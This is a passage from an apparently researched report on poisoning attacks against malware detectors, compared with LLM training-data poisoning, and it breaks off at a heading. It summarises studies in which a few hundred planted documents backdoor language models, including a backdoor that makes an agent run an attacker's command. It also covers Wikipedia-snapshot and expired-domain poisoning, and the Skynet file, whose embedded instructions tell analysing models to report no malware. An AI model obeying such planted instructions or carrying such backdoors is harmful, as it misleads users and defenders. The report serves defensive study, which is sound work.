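Most of these attacks involved a few thousand files or fewer, which one person could upload in days or weeks. The much larger numbers in the last column are based on the assumption that an attacker needs to control the same share of a training set whatever its size. If success depends instead on the number of files, 100 planted files might be enough for a training set of any size, and the attacker in the worked example would need only about 1,200 files in the corpus.

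In all eight experiments, the researchers put the files into the training data themselves, which amounts to setting both *k* and *s* to 1 in the formula.

### Mass-produced malware as a comparison

Some outsiders already supply a large part of the files vendors receive, apparently without meaning to influence training. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues studied the new files one company received on Wednesday, November 18, 2015. They chose that day because it fell in the busiest week of the quarter and Wednesdays usually brought the most files. Of the 1,261,882 new files, 172,612 were ordinary Windows programs.

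One malware family, Allaple, accounted for 54,097 of the day's Windows programs, or 31%. Allaple is a worm that saves many different copies of itself on each machine it infects, and it was already more than ten years old. Virut, which inserts itself into harmless programs, accounted for another 16,328. The ten largest families made up 53%.

More recent data show a weaker version of the same pattern over a whole year. Van Liebergen and colleagues collected 235 million files, of which 19.4 million (8%) were Berbew. Berbew's share of the full feed would have been lower, because they skipped most undetected files. A random sample of 20 million files from their collection would have included about 1.6 million Berbew files.

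Careful selection reduces such shares but doesn't eliminate them. In EMBER2024, twelve families each contributed more than 10,000 files to the training and test sets. Each family made up over 0.3% of the total, five times the share in the worked example. A family isn't always the work of one group, but thousands of related files can remain after duplicate filtering and random sampling.

Allaple is a worm and spread by copying itself onto other people's machines, an advantage PageFold's author lacks. Allaple and Berbew files are also recognisable as malware, so their effective share would be close to zero for an attacker who needs files labelled "clean".

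The company's intake that Wednesday also included a closer match for PageFold. About 265,000 files, or 21% of the total, were components of firmware, the software that starts a computer. VirusTotal had recently launched a firmware analysis service, and in the preceding weeks it had uploaded many firmware images and asked vendors to do the same. Most of these files were presumably harmless. A bulk upload of clean files can therefore make up a fifth of a security company's daily intake, at least when VirusTotal itself organises it.

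However, the firmware probably would not have reached the training set of an ordinary Windows detector. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues excluded all of it when they limited their study to ordinary Windows programs, and a vendor could do the same.

PageFold would pass that filter, and it would make up a larger share of the clean files than of the total intake. When the researchers first looked up the day's Windows programs on VirusTotal, only 21,483 had no detections. If 390 variants of PageFold had arrived that day, they would have made up 1.8% of the undetected programs. Across all file types, VirusTotal received about half a million new undetected files a day in late 2021, and 390 would have been only 0.07% of those. PageFold's share would be smaller still if a vendor also collected clean files from software publishers and app stores.

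### A range for one outsider

The estimates below are for an attacker who uses one free VirusTotal account at its full quota for a year, submitting 182,500 files. They assume that the vendor receives every file, labels it as the attacker wants, and trains on 20 million files in total.

| How the vendor selects files | Planted files in the training set | Effective share |
|---|---|---|
| One per structural fingerprint, and all planted files have the same one | 1 at most | 0.000005% |
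| Evenly from 375 million files | About 9,700 | 0.05% |
| Evenly from 235 million files | About 15,500 | 0.08% |
| One per structural fingerprint, and every planted file has a different one | About 110,000 | 0.55% |

The estimated share of the training data an outsider could control ranges from almost nothing to 0.55%. It is almost nothing if the attacker makes small changes to one program and the vendor removes near-duplicates. Reaching 0.55% requires 182,500 programs with different structures, and a vendor that discards most other people's files as duplicates but doesn't notice that all the planted files came from the same account. The 0.55% estimate also uses the collection that left out most undetected files. A vendor with the full feed would have more files to choose from, so the attacker's share would be lower.

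A real attacker would probably control well below 0.05% of the training data, because vendors don't download every file, some files get the wrong label, and few people could produce so many different programs. Someone with a botnet or many accounts could exceed 0.55%, since the share grows roughly in proportion to the number of files submitted. If half the training set is clean, each figure doubles when measured as a share of the clean class alone.

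## Comparison with poisoning of web-scale training data

An attacker may need to plant a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of examples. The best evidence on this comes from large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, mostly from the public web.

### How web text and images reach a model

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies much of the text in web-scale training data. Developers extract the words from each page, remove duplicates, and filter out pages that are in the wrong language or look badly written. Image datasets often contain only web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images separately, because storing and republishing billions of them would be expensive and could break copyright law.

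An outsider can put content into web-scale training data by publishing a page, commenting on someone else's page, editing Wikipedia, or taking over a website that a dataset already lists.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks. The first works on datasets distributed as lists of image addresses, because the images at those addresses can change while the list stays the same. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

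Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in a typical large dataset. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is roughly 41,000 of about 408 million images. Older datasets were more exposed. About 6.5% of the images in a 2010 face dataset were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M, which dates from 2021.

The researchers bought some of the domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they could make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

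The second attack targets Wikipedia, which asks developers to use its regular snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contains when it is copied. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when the snapshot would reach each article, usually to within about half an hour. They estimated that a well-timed attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They made no edits, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

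Some of these weaknesses have since been fixed. Six of the image datasets now publish a hash of each image, so a downloader can reject any image that has changed. This check also rejects harmless images. Only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset matched their original hashes. Vendors of malware detectors have less need for this defence, because a vendor that stores a file doesn't have to download it again from a site that may have a new owner.

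### Comments on other people's pages

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a much larger part of the web. They estimated how often a comment left on a random page would end up in training data, using a calculation much like the one for planted malware files:

chance of inclusion = 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The first number is the share of about 182,000 sampled Common Crawl pages that had comments. The second is the share of planted comments that survived text extraction, and the third is the share of surviving comments whose pages then passed the filters. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them, so their estimate doesn't account for websites' defences against automated posting.

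Once a comment was on a page, it had about a 4% chance of reaching the training data. By comparison, the public malware dataset EMBER2024 includes roughly 0.7% of VirusTotal's new files.

Reaching the training data doesn't guarantee a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues trained models on data that included planted text favouring one company over a rival. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the data, their largest model chose that company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training to follow instructions, the figures were 54% and 51%.

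### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of planted documents or their share of the training data matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Larger models were trained on more text, so the same number of planted documents made up a smaller share of it.

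Each planted document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training text, attacking the largest model would have required more than 5,000 documents.

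The pattern also held when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found the same in 161 fine-tuning runs with a different behaviour, though no attack worked with fewer than 750 planted examples.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a leading model, which would have far more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, argues that attackers have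 more trouble getting any poisoned documents into the training data than producing enough of them.

### Harder behaviours need more

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving two of the same researchers, tested a backdoor that was meant to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. With 250 planted documents, the backdoor didn't work after post-training in any of five runs across three model sizes. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was planted, or about 500,000 documents for the largest model, it worked at least once in 32 tries on 93% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and 10% with another.

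Neither number nor share fully explains these results. The table shows what happened with 50,000 planted documents and the less effective trigger.

| Model size | Share of text planted | Prompts on which the backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Each row comes from a single training run, and repeated runs elsewhere in the study varied widely, so the jump in the middle may be due to chance.

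The number of examples an attack needs also depends on the trigger's complexity. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) used triggers that required several separate strings to appear together. Triggers with more strings needed more examples, and with ten strings, most runs fell short of the target even with 10,000 examples.

The poisoned share of the training data still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the loss of quality on ordinary text grew roughly as a power law in the poisoned share.

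### Why a fixed number might be enough

A neural network trains on one batch of examples at a time, adjusting its parameters slightly to reduce its errors on each batch. Clean text rarely contains the trigger phrase, so clean batches do little to correct the link between the phrase and gibberish, while each planted document strengthens it. Adding more clean text mostly just spaces the planted documents further apart during training.

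Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. This fits their finding that attacks needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may make up for dilution by clean data. Clean data does have some effect, however, since a backdoor slowly faded when the researchers continued training on it alone.

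Another possible reason is that neural networks can develop their own internal features, including one that detects the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a simplified version of this mathematically. They asked how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it shifts an example from its normal values, when a fraction π of the data is poisoned:

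- with fixed features, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2)
- with learned features, it grows as π^(−1/4)

If the poisoned share of the training data falls to a hundredth of its previous value, a model with fixed features needs a trigger 10 times as strong, while a model that learns its features needs one only about 3.2 times as strong. The required strength depends on the share in both cases, so the analysis helps explain why tiny shares can work in neural networks, but not why the required number of poisoned samples would stay constant.

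### Why decision trees may be different

Many malware detectors use decision trees, which sort files using tests on fixed features, such as whether a file is larger than 2 megabytes. Gradient boosting, a common method, builds the trees one after another, with each tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. At each branch, it chooses the test that most reduces the total error across the files that reach that branch.

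Suppose 100 variants of PageFold share a pattern, and the vendor trains on 600,000 files. A test for the pattern can improve the detector's verdicts on those 100 files, while a test for a common trait can improve its verdicts on thousands. If the vendor moves to 20 million files, the test for the common trait becomes about 33 times as valuable, but the test for the pattern still helps with only 100 files. A detector can hold only a limited number of tests, so training may never add one for the pattern.

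Correct labels make the attack harder, because a detector that already recognises PageFold as clean has almost no error for training to correct. Popular programs for building decision trees also group each feature's values into a limited number of ranges before training, so a rare planted value can fall into the same range as ordinary ones.

A weak point in this argument is that later trees concentrate on the remaining errors. A small group of files that the detector keeps misclassifying could eventually get its own split, however large the rest of the training set is. Mislabelled files and clean files that resemble malware are likely to form such groups. For attacks that use them, the number of attacker-supplied files could matter more than their share of the training set, even in decision trees.

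### Evidence from tree models and malware detectors

Decision trees can learn backdoors. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in random forests, which combine many trees as boosted trees do, worked at least 99% of the time on two small image datasets, but the planted examples made up 5% to 20% of the data. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024) tested boosted trees and neural networks on two tasks using insurance data. A few added examples were enough for one task, while attacks on the other were very ineffective, so an attack's success depends on more than the type of model.

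Experiments on malware detectors haven't separated the effect of the number of poisoned files from the effect of their share of the training set. Severi and colleagues planted different numbers of files but kept the training set at 600,000, so number and share rose together. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) has the same problem, because it poisoned a boosted-tree detector at many rates but trained it on at most 2,000 files.

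When Severi and colleagues attacked a neural network, success depended more on how many features the pattern changed than on how many files they planted. An attacker may therefore be able to make up for planting few files by using a more conspicuous pattern, which fits the trade-off that Seddik and Seddik describe.

A direct test would be fairly simple, but nobody appears to have published one. Researchers could plant the same 100 files in training sets of 600,000, 2 million and 12 million files, all drawn from the public SOREL-20M dataset, and compare the results for tree-based models and neural networks.

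### The two settings compared

| | Web-scale models | Malware detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Who may contribute | Anyone who can publish a page, comment or edit Wikipedia | Anyone who can upload to a multi-scanner, though some other channels require an account, a customer's machine or a publisher's identity |
| Labels | None for ordinary text, captions for images | "Malicious" or "clean" for every training file |
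| View of contributors | Usually not presumed hostile | Often presumed hostile |
| Retraining | Costly, so full retraining is infrequent | Frequent, within about a month in one case at Elastic |
| Can outsiders inspect the data? | Yes for open datasets, generally not for commercial ones | Yes for research datasets, generally not for vendors' own |

The biggest difference is probably who controls the labels. A planted web document can contain both the trigger and the response the attacker wants the model to learn, whereas PageFold contains only the pattern, and the vendor decides the label. Image datasets fall in between, since someone who buys an expired domain can change the picture but not the caption.

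Filters for web-scale training data mostly look for poor writing, and Graf and colleagues note that developers didn't design them to detect attacks. Vendors of malware detectors expect hostile files and scan everything they receive, but scanning does little to stop PageFold.

Frequent retraining gives the vendor of a malware detector more chances to remove planted files, but it also gives attackers more chances to add them. A language model's developer might have to repeat an expensive training run to be sure of removing a backdoor.

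Open datasets help both defenders and attackers. Anyone can search them for planted text, but an attacker can also run the published filters on a document before posting it. A vendor's private training set reveals less to an attacker, but independent researchers can't check whether anyone has poisoned it.

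## What the public record of poisoning contains

The public record of poisoning outside the laboratory is thin, and most of it comes from the companies involved.

A case counts here as documented poisoning of a learned malware detector if it passes four tests:

1. Somebody planted the files deliberately.
2. The files entered a security company's commercial pipeline.
3. The company's product behaved differently as a result.
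4. A learned model was affected, not only a signature.

The first test excludes accidents, the second excludes simulations, and the third separates successful attacks from attempts. The fourth matters because a single planted file can produce a bad signature, however large the vendor's corpus is. An attack on signatures is therefore poor evidence of how many files an attacker would need to change a learned model.

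### Microsoft's false detections of March 2013

On March 7, 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software started flagging three harmless programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson portal service and a utility called File Scout. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected the detections and released fixes within eight hours. Batchelder, Microsoft's antimalware research director, later told Reuters it took about six hours to work out what had happened.

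Somebody had attacked the automated system that created detections from incoming files. The day before, the system had received hundreds of clean files containing fragments of the patterns Microsoft and other vendors used to recognise malware. Batchelder and Jia count about 300 such files between March 6 and April 12. None had appeared in real use. The sender uploaded them to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address.

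The fragments were in a part of the file that normally holds data such as icons and text, so the program's own code was still clean. Microsoft's system misclassified the altered file as disguised malware and created a "proactive" signature for it, apparently a type meant to catch related files as well. The signature was based on the clean code, so it matched genuine programs too. Many other vendors wrote signatures for the altered files and passed the files on. One of Microsoft's partners had a false positive of its own because of a copied signature.

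A second wave, of about 2,000 junk files, started on April 29 and was still going on in October. It tested a weakness in another type of signature, Microsoft's "static" signatures, which identified a file partly by a short checksum. Two different files can have the same checksum, so if Microsoft wrote a signature for a junk file that shared one with a harmless program, its software could block the harmless program too. One junk file matched VisualBoyAdvance, a program for playing old Nintendo games on a computer. Batchelder and Jia describe the outcome as "almost" a false positive.

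The junk files also contained signature fragments meant to make trusted vendors' engines detect them, because Microsoft took those vendors' verdicts into account. Some vendors shared the files with outside testers, which is how two of the files ended up in AV-Test's August collection. Testers check their samples but ultimately trust the vendors who supply them.

Batchelder and Jia thought the sender was still learning how the industry's systems worked. They expected a later stage in which an attacker would pick a particular company's program and get antivirus software to block it. To find out whether anyone had already tried this on Microsoft, they searched three months of records for false positives that looked like tests. They found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

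They also looked for forged telemetry. They reported receiving "suspect telemetry" every month and listed Tor among the ways attackers submitted it, but their monitoring of Tor users found no forgery. One in 100,000 of Microsoft's endpoints used Tor. Those machines seemed to be infected four times as often as others, yet they sent junk telemetry at a tenth of the usual rate. This is weak evidence that nobody was forging telemetry, because an attacker could have sent forged reports over an ordinary connection.

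Microsoft then changed its system to recognise altered clean files automatically and to use only static signatures for them. It also required static signatures to match a file's SHA-1 hash, a much longer fingerprint than the checksum. It started monitoring telemetry for anomalies, and it listed a working group with other vendors among its changes.

The March attack passes the first three tests but not the fourth. It changed signatures, which Microsoft could withdraw the same day. Some vendors may have trained models on the altered files, labelled "malicious", but neither account mentions this. Three hundred files would be only 0.0015% of a training set of 20 million. They would probably have had little effect on a model's general accuracy, but they could still have affected its verdicts on the programs they imitated.

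### Other vendors in 2012 and 2013

Kaspersky's products had a similar problem a few months earlier, in November 2012, when they flagged the Steam gaming client, a game centre from the Russian internet company Mail.ru, and the Chinese messaging program QQ. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) blames a coordinated attack by somebody the company never identified.

By this account, the company had received several dozen slightly modified copies of the three programs over several months, through VirusTotal and other exchanges. Each contained a piece of malicious code, and Kaspersky's staff came to think that the attackers had put it exactly where automated systems would search. The systems judged the copies malicious and stored them in the company's malware database.

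The false positives began only when the programs' real developers released updates. Kaspersky's system compared the new versions with its database, found the doctored copies, and flagged the updates as malicious too. The company changed its detection algorithms, but doctored files kept arriving throughout 2013.

Of the malware cases, this one comes closest to passing the fourth test. A system that judges new files by their similarity to labelled examples works much like a simple form of machine learning, and planted examples changed this system's verdicts on files the attacker had never touched. It's unclear, though, whether a learned model made the comparison. The evidence is also weaker than in Microsoft's case, because Eugene Kaspersky published this detailed account while defending his company against an accusation that it had carried out such attacks itself.

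Two other vendors described similar files to Reuters. Avast employees found many doctored network drivers, duplicated for different language versions. AVG's former chief technology officer, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, recalled waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years, with the last in early 2013. The waves stopped after AVG set up special filters and improved its detection engine. Neither vendor named a false positive that these files had caused.

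Antivirus companies discussed the attacks in October 2013 at a private meeting in Berlin, during the conference where Microsoft presented its findings. Eugene Kaspersky writes that participants considered two main suspects, another antivirus vendor and a powerful attacker adjusting its malware to avoid detection. Avast's chief operating officer, Ondrej Vlcek, suspected well-equipped malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. Batchelder told Microsoft's staff not to look for the culprit, because fixing the weakness mattered more.

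### Experiments with copied detections

Attacks like these are more damaging when vendors copy one another's verdicts, and several experiments had already shown that they did. In 2009, a German computer magazine created a clean file and asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it. The magazine then uploaded the file to VirusTotal, where more than 20 scanners detected it some months later, according to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist.

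Kaspersky repeated the experiment with more files for a press tour in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 clean files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times over the following days. After ten days, other companies' products detected all ten of the falsely flagged files, with up to 14 companies detecting a file. (Later press reports sometimes merged this experiment with the magazine's.)

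Fourteen was a maximum. ESET (2010), whose own engine flagged none of the files, pointed out that several vendors had detected only one or two of them. Kaspersky acknowledged that some detections probably came from aggressive rules of thumb rather than copying. Results for the ten files without a false detection could have helped to separate the two explanations, but Kaspersky's post gives none.

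Kaspersky said it wanted to draw attention to antivirus tests that count a file as malware because several engines detect it, and so penalize vendors for correctly ignoring a harmless file. Kaspersky and ESET disagreed about the demonstration, but a researcher from each company wrote in Securelist's *Cascading false positives* that false positives do spread from vendor to vendor and that VirusTotal was not to blame.

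An accident a few weeks later provided better evidence of copying. In March 2010, Panda Security published a harmless file that its own servers deliberately flagged, so that customers could check their connection to its cloud service. Ten days after Panda's first recorded detection, Kaspersky's engine identified the file as Bredolab, an unrelated family of backdoor programs.

By the middle of May, 22 more engines on VirusTotal had flagged the file, and 14 of them called it Bredolab. The shared name suggests copying, because several engines might independently find an unusual file suspicious but would be unlikely to choose the same wrong family. Some of these engines were related, so the 14 matches may reflect fewer than 14 separate decisions to copy. Kaspersky removed its detection after Panda wrote about the case.

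Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran its own test in 2012 or earlier, which its chief executive, Boris Sharov, described to KrebsOnSecurity. Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory two clean files with small modifications and explained that they were harmless. The laboratory quickly replied that seven products detected them. A week later, half of the antivirus products detected them, although Dr.Web had never flagged either file.

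Sharov concluded that many vendors followed the leaders, and that a company that analysed every file itself would never be fooled this way. Microsoft's case suggests otherwise, since its own system analysed the altered printer files and misclassified them. In 2025, Willems's test of UltraAV suggested that copying had continued after these experiments.

In all of these experiments, somebody's file changed the behaviour of commercial products. None of them provides evidence about learned models.

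### The allegation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported that Kaspersky had secretly sabotaged its competitors for more than ten years. The report relied on two anonymous former employees, who said they belonged to a small group that knew about the operation. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said the activity peaked between 2009 and 2013.

According to the former employees, Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals for copying the company's work. Researchers spent weeks or months studying how competitors' products detected malware. They then added bad code to widely used programs and anonymously sent the doctored files to VirusTotal, hoping competitors would flag the genuine programs too. Microsoft was supposedly a target because many smaller companies followed its detections.

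Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied running such a campaign and described the sources as disgruntled. It said the 2010 experiment was the only one of its kind. The 20 files in that experiment were harmless and had no use, so detecting them as malware would not have disrupted anyone's computer.

The doctored files existed, since several vendors described receiving them, but nobody has publicly shown who made them. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on Microsoft. The method the former employees described matches Microsoft's account, but Microsoft had presented that account publicly almost two years earlier, so someone without inside knowledge could have given the same description.

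Others in the industry were doubtful. Sharov, whose company competed with Kaspersky in Russia, questioned the timing of the report, which came as relations between Russia and the United States were worsening. The Register's *I've seen Kaspersky slap his staff with a walrus penis* (2015), an opinion piece, found the claims suspicious and reported that even rivals feared a smear. These reactions don't disprove the allegation. Kaspersky had a motive, had complained publicly about copying, and had already planted false detections once, though openly. But the allegation rests on two people whose identities and evidence the public can't check.

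Even if the allegation is true, it wouldn't pass the fourth test, because the former employees said that competitors' products flagged harmless files but didn't claim that anyone had corrupted a learned model.

### The case called "VirusTotal Poisoning"

Only one public malware case includes an explicit claim that planted files poisoned training data. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by an American non-profit research organisation, lists it as "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at McAfee reported it after noticing an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family.

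Researchers found that somebody had submitted many samples of the same ransomware to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples contained equivalent text strings and had the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. They discovered that somebody had made the variants from an original file with metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code. Some of the variants didn't work, but several vendors still classified them as the ransomware.

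According to MITRE's entry, the variants "poisoned the dataset" that machine-learning models use to identify this family. The entry cites no references and doesn't name a vendor or a model, give the number of variants, or compare a model's accuracy before and after they arrived. The case therefore shows that the variants changed how vendors classified files, but not that they affected a model.

The motive is also unknown. The uploader may have wanted to corrupt training data, or may only have been testing metame, just as malware authors tested their programs on Anubis.

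The harm the variants could have done to a model is hard to judge. A broken copy of ransomware labelled as ransomware is close to a correct example, and training on it might help a detector recognise altered copies. But a large number of these copies could give one original file too much influence over what a model learns about the family. Removing near-duplicates would probably have discarded the variants that were 98% similar, but might have kept those that were 74% similar.

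The case appears in three entries that all go back to the same McAfee report, so the repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. keithmanville (2020), in *added VirusTotal case-study*, recorded it in an early version of MITRE's collection and credited Christiaan Beek of McAfee. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, later copied the description and filed it under "Ingest Poisoning".

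### Gmail and Tay

Attacks on learned models are easier to find outside malware detection. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how advanced groups of spammers tried to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

The spammers' messages already reached Gmail, so the false reports targeted only the labels, like a dishonest false-positive report to an antivirus vendor.

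Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attempts shifted the filter, even temporarily. He recommends limiting how much any small group of users contributes to the training data, comparing each new model with the previous one on the same traffic, and refusing to release a model that fails on a carefully chosen set of examples.

Another MITRE entry describes a poisoning attack with an obvious effect. Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and a coordinated group of users bombarded it with racist and offensive messages, partly through a function that made it repeat what they wrote. According to MITRE, Tay then started producing similar language unprompted. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours of launch.

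Tay passes all four tests if applied to messages instead of files. It was an unusually easy target because it learned from strangers almost immediately and published the results.

### Cases from 2024 to 2026

No confirmed poisoning attack on a commercial malware detector from 2024 to 2026 appears to be public, though the evidence for this is limited. MITRE's first 45 case studies contain none, but their latest incident dates from July 2025, so they cover little of the past year.

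The closest incident in those entries is Skynet, a malware prototype that somebody in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal. Check Point Research reported it in June 2025. The file contained written instructions telling any language model that analysed it to report that it found no malware. The instructions didn't work on the models Check Point tested.

Skynet was an attempt at evasion, not poisoning. Such an attempt could also poison training data if vendors start using language models to label training files. An instruction that caused the model to misclassify a file would then give that file a false label, and another detector might learn from it.

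Some reports use the word "poisoning" more loosely. Trend Micro says one of its submissions to MITRE is based on a "real-world data poisoning attack" against an AI model stored in the cloud, but MITRE lists the case as an exercise. The company's researchers had found more than 8,000 poorly protected online storage systems for software, many of which would have let an outsider replace the AI models inside. That is a serious weakness, but it involves tampering with finished models and does not involve malware detectors.

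Researchers have come closer to passing these tests than any known attacker. Lan and colleagues (AndroVenom) and Yang and colleagues (Bi-Iocane) got real antivirus engines to flag harmless files. But both teams only simulated the training, so their work fails the third and fourth tests for commercial detectors.

### The cases against the four tests

In the table's two cases outside malware, a false report or a chat message counts as a planted file. "Not shown" means that nobody has published evidence either way.

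| Case | Planted deliberately? | Entered a commercial pipeline? | Product changed? | Learned model affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German magazine's experiment, 2009 | Yes, as a test | Yes | Yes, more than 20 scanners | Not shown |
| Kaspersky's experiment, 2010 | Yes, as a test | Yes | Yes, up to 14 companies per file | Not shown |
| Panda's test file, 2010 | No | Yes | Yes, more than 20 engines | Not shown |
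| Dr.Web's experiment, 2012 or earlier | Yes, as a test | Yes | Yes, half of the products | Not shown |
| Doctored files at AVG and Avast, until 2013 | Yes, according to the vendors | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Kaspersky's false positives, November 2012 | Yes, according to the company | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Microsoft's false positives, March 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, signatures |
| Junk files sent from April 2013 | Yes | Yes | Almost at Microsoft; other vendors added signatures | Not shown |
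| Sabotage by Kaspersky, reported in 2015 | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Not alleged |
| Ransomware variants, 2020 | Yes, but the motive is unknown | Yes | Yes, several vendors classified them as ransomware | Claimed, not shown |
| Gmail, 2017 to 2018 | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Targeted, effect not shown |
| Tay, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to MITRE |

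## Why so few cases are known

Outsiders have been able to send files to security vendors for many years, yet the public record contains no confirmed case of a poisoned commercial malware detector. One explanation is that successful poisoning is rare. The argument runs as follows:

1. The channels have been open for about two decades.
2. Attackers had reason to use them.
3. Somebody would have noticed a successful attack.
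4. Whoever noticed it would have published it.
5. So successful attacks are rare.

Successful poisoning could be rare because attackers lack access or a motive, even if vendors protect their training data poorly. It may also be more common than the few known cases suggest, since successful attacks could go unnoticed or unpublished.

### Open channels and access to training data

VirusTotal has taken files from the public since 2004, and malware authors were testing their programs on the Anubis sandbox soon afterwards. But a poisoner also needs a vendor that trains a detector on those files, so attackers have had less opportunity than those two decades suggest. Microsoft's automated system was still turning incoming files into signatures in 2013, and in 2025 CrowdStrike described the industry's move to machine learning as unfinished.

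An attacker who can upload files through an open page may still have no access to the training data. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data were public. The paper compares these answers with a review of attack research that focused on image recognition. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers reviewed, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three more than 30%. The paper concludes that researchers often assume the attacker has too much access. It also notes that vendors keep secret which features their malware detectors use, which makes an attack harder to design.

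However, the survey question was about access to the finished training data, not where the data came from. Among respondents who called their training data inaccessible, 17% took more than half of it from public sources. A vendor that trains on files from VirusTotal could truthfully call its training data inaccessible too.

Studies of malware detectors also tend to assume much smaller shares than the image studies, often 1% or less. Some assume an attacker who knows very little about the detector, and in the Bi-Iocane experiments the attacker knows nothing about it. In Yang and colleagues' Jigsaw Puzzle experiments, when the attacker could see only a tenth of the training data, the backdoor's success rate fell from 95% to 49% for one malware family, but only from 98% to 95% for another.

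The replies show that an attacker may not need to know much about a detector. They are weaker on whether planted files would reach its training data, because no experiment has measured how many would get through a vendor's collection and selection.

### Why most attackers would choose evasion

An attacker trying to evade a detector learns after every attempt whether it worked. In the Bi-Iocane experiments, Yang and colleagues found small edits that made an antivirus engine miss 91% of malware files on average, with about two seconds of scanning per file. Their altered files didn't have to run, so an attacker who needs working malware would take longer, but the feedback would still be almost immediate.

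An attacker may wait months for the vendor to label the planted files and retrain the detector, and nobody tells the attacker whether the poisoning worked. If the detector later catches the malware, the attacker can't tell whether the vendor discarded the files, gave them a label the attacker didn't intend, or trained on them without the model learning the pattern. Batchelder and Jia also listed six things an attacker would want to learn beforehand about a vendor's automation, including which files it accepts and whose verdicts it relies on.

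Suppose a poisoning campaign takes 60 days of work and succeeds one time in ten, while getting a single file past the detector by trial and error takes one day. A working backdoor then takes 600 days of work on average, so it saves work only if it hides more than 600 files before it stops working. A group that alters its files automatically would have to hide even more, because it spends less time on each file.

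Real attackers don't seem to need even the more elaborate kinds of evasion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. Many academic attacks depend on gradients, which show how a model's output responds to small changes in its input. Galloway and colleagues found malware carrying lists of sandbox addresses, so some attackers do study vendors' systems, but they used what they learned to avoid analysis.

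### Who might still prefer poisoning

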